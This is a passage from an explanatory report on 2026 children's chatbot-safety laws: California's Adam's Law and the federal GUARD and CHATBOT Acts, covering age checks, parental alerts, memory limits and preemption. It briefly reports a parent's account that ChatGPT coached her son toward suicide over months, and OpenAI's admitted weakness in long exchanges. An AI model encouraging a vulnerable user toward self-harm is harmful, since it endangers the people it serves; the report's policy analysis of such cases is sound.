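On 28 August, legislators amended the bill again, narrowing the circumstances in which families could sue. OpenAI supported the bill in a letter to Newsom the same day, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relied on a Politico report, Altman had tried to speak to the governor about the legislation. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week, and there is no public evidence that Altman obtained the amendments.

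OpenAI's letter shows that it wanted more permissive rules on memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to another. The company argued that memory helps ChatGPT teach teenagers and recognise worrying patterns. OpenAI's policy chief repeated the point in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) and tied the bill to the company's work on the ballot proposal. The final text is more permissive about memory than the earlier versions, as the table shows.

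| Provision | SB 1119 in April 2026 | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | One of two permitted responses to a credible and imminent threat |
| Chatbot's memory | Chats deleted within 48 hours unless a parent changes the setting | Off by default, but companies may leave it on for users aged 16 and 17 if they add effective controls |
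| Independent audits | Every year | First by 1 January 2029, then every two years; companies with revenue below $500 million exempt until 2032 |
| Damages in family lawsuits | Actual and punitive | Actual only; emotional harm must amount to serious distress |

Automatically deleting a chatbot's memory might have kept it from building a relationship with a child, but it could also have destroyed evidence like the chats the Raines found on Adam's phone. The signed law requires companies to keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years after they notify a parent of a threat or learn that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves.

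The final text includes the reported limits on chatbot sessions. By default, a child may use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and up to two hours a day across all of a company's chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. The limits address the weakness in long exchanges that OpenAI has admitted, but a teenager could switch to another company's chatbot when the time runs out.

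The bill, by then named Adam's Law, passed the Assembly 64 to 4 on 31 August, and the Senate accepted the final version that night. The Raines thanked its authors in a joint statement and called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed it ten days later in a package of 13 bills on children's online safety, which also included a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s. The Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) and other reports of the signing do not list AB 2023. Its authors had joined Padilla on SB 1119, which probably made a second bill unnecessary.

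Families can now sue over failures in crisis response, default settings, notices and barred outputs. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The law adds to existing remedies, so it doesn't displace lawsuits like the Raines'.

Most of the companies' new duties begin on 1 July 2027, and the attorney general has until 1 January 2028 to open the complaints system. SB 1119 also deletes the parts of SB 243 that apply to known minors, such as the reminder every three hours. It does not delay this deletion, and California laws without an urgency clause normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. Companies may therefore have fewer specific duties towards children in the first half of 2027 than they have now, although SB 243's suicide protocol will still apply.

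## The bills in Congress the Raines supported

Matthew and Maria Raine have backed one chatbot bill in Congress by name, the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. In April 2026 they also signed a letter opposing weaker proposals, apparently including the rival CHATBOT Act. Senate committees approved both bills in 2026, but neither appears to have reached a full Senate vote by early December.

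### What the GUARD Act would do

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill on 28 October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and four other senators. Maria Raine and Megan Garcia spoke on Capitol Hill that day. KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, reported Raine's account that ChatGPT had coached Adam to suicide over several months, although it called her "Marie" and misnamed the bill. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Hawley's office, mentions parents at the launch without naming them. Neither source mentions the foundation.

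The sponsors overstated some of their evidence. Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". In the Common Sense Media survey, a similar share had tried an AI companion at least once, but far fewer relied on one for emotional support.

Hawley rewrote the bill for its markup, the session where a committee debates, amends and votes on it. The new text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of two ways: by showing persistent affection or responding to a user's emotional disclosures, or by keeping up a persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Character.AI's characters clearly fit this definition. ChatGPT may fit when a teenager confides in it, but probably not when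 it explains algebra. The bill has no rule for classifying a product that does both.

A company that offers an AI companion would have to make every user open an account and verify that they are an adult. It would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners verified their age, and check again periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Users could show government identification, or the company could rely on age information from a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store if that information came from verified identification. The bill also allows any other "commercially reasonable" method for determining whether someone is an adult. The company would have to bar minors from using the companion.

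Other duties would apply to all chatbots except those limited to a narrow purpose. A chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and could not claim to be a therapist, doctor or other licensed professional. It would also have to tell users regularly that it doesn't provide psychological, medical, legal or financial services.

The bill would make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or "solicits, induces, or coerces" them to commit suicide, injure themselves or commit violence. Offenders could be fined up to $250,000 per offence but not imprisoned. Breaking the rules on age checks, disclosure or minors' access would carry a civil penalty of up to the same amount. Federal and state attorneys general would enforce those rules, and families would get no new right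 to sue.

The bill does not require companies to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service or alert a parent. If ChatGPT fell outside the definition of a companion, a 16-year-old could still tell it about a suicide plan, and the bill would not require OpenAI to notify anyone. The Raines' support for the bill therefore rests on preventing a child's relationship with a chatbot, or on punishing a company when its chatbot pushes a child towards suicide.

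### How the text changed before the vote

AGORA's *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025), a copy of the original bill in a database of AI legislation, shows how much Hawley changed.

| Provision | As introduced, October 2025 | Markup version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification | All chatbots except narrow-purpose ones | AI companions only |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of a conversation |
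| Crime concerning sexual content | Offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | Offering one that engages minors in such conduct or gives them such material |
| Crime concerning suicide | Offering a chatbot that encourages, promotes or coerces suicide | Offering one that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The revised bill raised the fines but would require prosecutors to prove more. The conduct the Raines allege is easier to describe as encouragement, which the original bill covered, than as solicitation or inducement.

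The change to age verification may be smaller than it looks. The original definition covered chatbots "designed to" encourage companionship or emotional interaction, so OpenAI could have argued that it designed ChatGPT for other things. The new definition depends more on how a chatbot behaves. If a court decided that ChatGPT's replies to distressed users made it a companion, OpenAI would have to verify every user's age or stop ChatGPT from replying that way.

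The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Roll Call. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House the same day, K-12 Dive reported.

### The parents' letter and the CHATBOT Act

Before the markup, the Raines, Garcia and Mandi Furniss, another parent who says a chatbot harmed her child, sent a letter to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees. Hundreds of other people signed it. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reports that all four parents planned to attend the markup. It identifies the Raines as parents, without mentioning the foundation.

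The letter objects to the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support" and to proposals that leave children and parents with most of the work. It doesn't name the CHATBOT Act, but OpenAI supported that bill, which Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced two days before the markup.

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would let minors use chatbots under a parent's supervision. As originally written, it would require a child under 13 to use a family account, through which a parent controls the settings. A company would need a parent's consent before a teenager aged 13 to 17 could open an account, and would also have to offer the parent a family account. If the parent declined the family account, the teenager's settings would stay at their most protective level.

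A family account would let parents limit the time a child spends with a chatbot, turn off rewards and notifications, and stop the chatbot from sending messages the child hadn't asked for. Parents could also decide how long the chatbot remembers what a child tells it and read all of their conversations. The bill would ban advertising based on a minor's personal data. It would apply only to services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so it might not cover a social network that offers one as a side feature.

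Axios does not give OpenAI's reasons for supporting the bill, but they probably include that it lets teenagers remain customers, doesn't require age verification and builds on the kind of parental controls OpenAI already offers. The bill would still impose substantial requirements on OpenAI, which would need consent for every teenager it knew about and would have to show parents the complete chats. ACT, a trade group for app developers, called the bill "a workable start" in *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026), but wanted a stronger override of state laws.

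Some supporters of the narrower approach have other reasons. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, because bans would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank.

The Raines had good reason to call the CHATBOT Act too weak as introduced. It would have alerted parents when a child tried to get round their controls, but not when the child was suicidal. The Commerce Committee changed this before approving the bill by voice vote on 5 August. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that Cruz said the amended bill would require companies to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and to notify the parent if there was a linked family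 account. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from "materially assisting suicide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

The bill now goes further on alerts than both the GUARD Act and California's Adam's Law, under which telling a parent is optional. The parents wrote their letter before these amendments, and the Raines do not appear to have commented on the new version. The committee does not list the foundation among the bill's supporters.

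### What age checks would cost adults

Under the GUARD Act, an adult who wanted to talk to an AI companion about depression or an abusive marriage would first have to prove their age. That could link their legal identity to very private conversations, and a leak or court order could expose both. Some adults would probably stay away, which is why critics see age checks as a free-speech problem as well as a privacy one.

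Hawley's text answers part of this objection. Companies may collect only the data they need, must encrypt it when they transmit it, and may not sell or share it. Using information from an app store would also keep the identity document from the chatbot company, though the app store would still have to see it. These rules reduce the risk of a leak but don't let adults remain anonymous to everyone.

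The CHATBOT Act raises the same concern less directly. Its original text says that companies need not verify ages or collect new data about them. But a company can be liable if a reasonable person would have known that a user was a minor, so a cautious one might check everyone's age anyway. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the bill would require adults to hand over identifying information, but the original text does not support that claim.

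Under the weaker duty, a 15-year-old who convincingly poses as an adult could also avoid the consent rule and the family account. Lawmakers can close much of this gap only by making it harder for adults to use a chatbot without identifying themselves.

### Whether a ban would cut off useful help

ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) calls the bill a ban that would keep children off chatbots entirely. It argues that companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches, and that the bill gives parents no say. Hawley replies that the bill does not ban children from chatbots. He is right about the text, since children could still use a homework assistant that doesn't act as a companion.

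But teenagers sometimes mention distress while asking for help with homework. To keep minors as users, a company might train its assistant to end a conversation whenever a student mentions loneliness. A ban could therefore bring back the abrupt cut-offs that OpenAI had abandoned, and they would affect the teenagers who find it hardest to talk to anyone else.

The sponsors argue that the danger outweighs this benefit. Hawley said at the launch that chatbots use "fake empathy" to form relationships with children and that Congress should set "bright-line rules". Such rules are easier to enforce than a judgement about whether each conversation helped or harmed a child. However, research on teenagers is too limited to show that a complete ban would prevent more deaths than it caused, and the lawsuits cover only cases that ended badly.

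### Whether parental controls reach the right families

The main weakness of parental controls is that parents may not see a reason to use them. Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* reports that Garcia, like the parents in later cases, did not know what was happening because "there was no mechanism to tell her".

The CHATBOT Act would provide part of that mechanism. A parent would know that a teenager wanted an account, and the strictest settings would apply automatically. But the Raines thought Adam was using a study tool, so they might well have consented and never opened a family account. In that case, the amended bill, as Cruz described it, would have required only a crisis referral, which OpenAI says Adam received many times, and not an alert to his parents.

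The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that also criticised California's SB 243, objects for a different reason. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" for teenagers' access to AI. Cruz and Schatz reply that it gives control to parents, who could loosen the default settings and would not have to read their child's chats. Their reply is weaker for a 17-year-old whose parents want him to decide for himself, because he would still need their consent. A teenager with an abusive parent would face a greater risk, since that parent could refuse consent or read all of the teenager's chats.

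The two bills would work better together than alone. Congress could keep minors away from chatbots built as companions, as the GUARD Act proposes, and require crisis alerts from the general-purpose assistants they could still use. In their letter, the parents treat the proposals as rivals because senators might pass only the easier one.

### Prospects in Congress and the override of state laws

After the August vote, Cruz said he would seek passage in the full Senate and keep negotiating with the House. The House had passed its own package of child-safety bills on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate made the package's future unclear. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

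Congress could also weaken the protections the Raines won in California, though neither chatbot bill would obviously do so. The GUARD Act preserves state laws that are at least as protective, and the CHATBOT Act, as introduced, overrides only those that conflict with it. The CHATBOT Act also lets states give "greater protection to children", but it defines a child as someone under 13, which leaves some doubt about whether stricter state rules for teenagers, such as those in Adam's Law, would stand.

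Broader federal proposals pose more risk to state laws such as Adam's Law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought a federal standard that would override state AI laws, although it told officials not to propose overriding lawful child-safety protections. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft with a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the override would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Adam's Law mostly regulates how companies offer chatbots to children, so it would probably survive. But a company could argue that the law also targets development, because preventing the outputs it lists would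 require changing how a model is trained.

Days later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for federal legislation on children's online safety and age verification. Unless such a deal exempted state chatbot laws, families could gain federal rules for social media but lose state rules on crisis alerts and the right to sue.

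The case for a single national standard is strongest where state laws are weak. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that some new state laws contain wording that exempts most of the popular chatbots. A strong federal minimum would help children in those states, and Congress could set one without overriding stricter laws elsewhere.

The dispute was still unresolved on 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had opposed every federal override attempt since December 2025. The Raines do not appear to have taken a public position on federal override.
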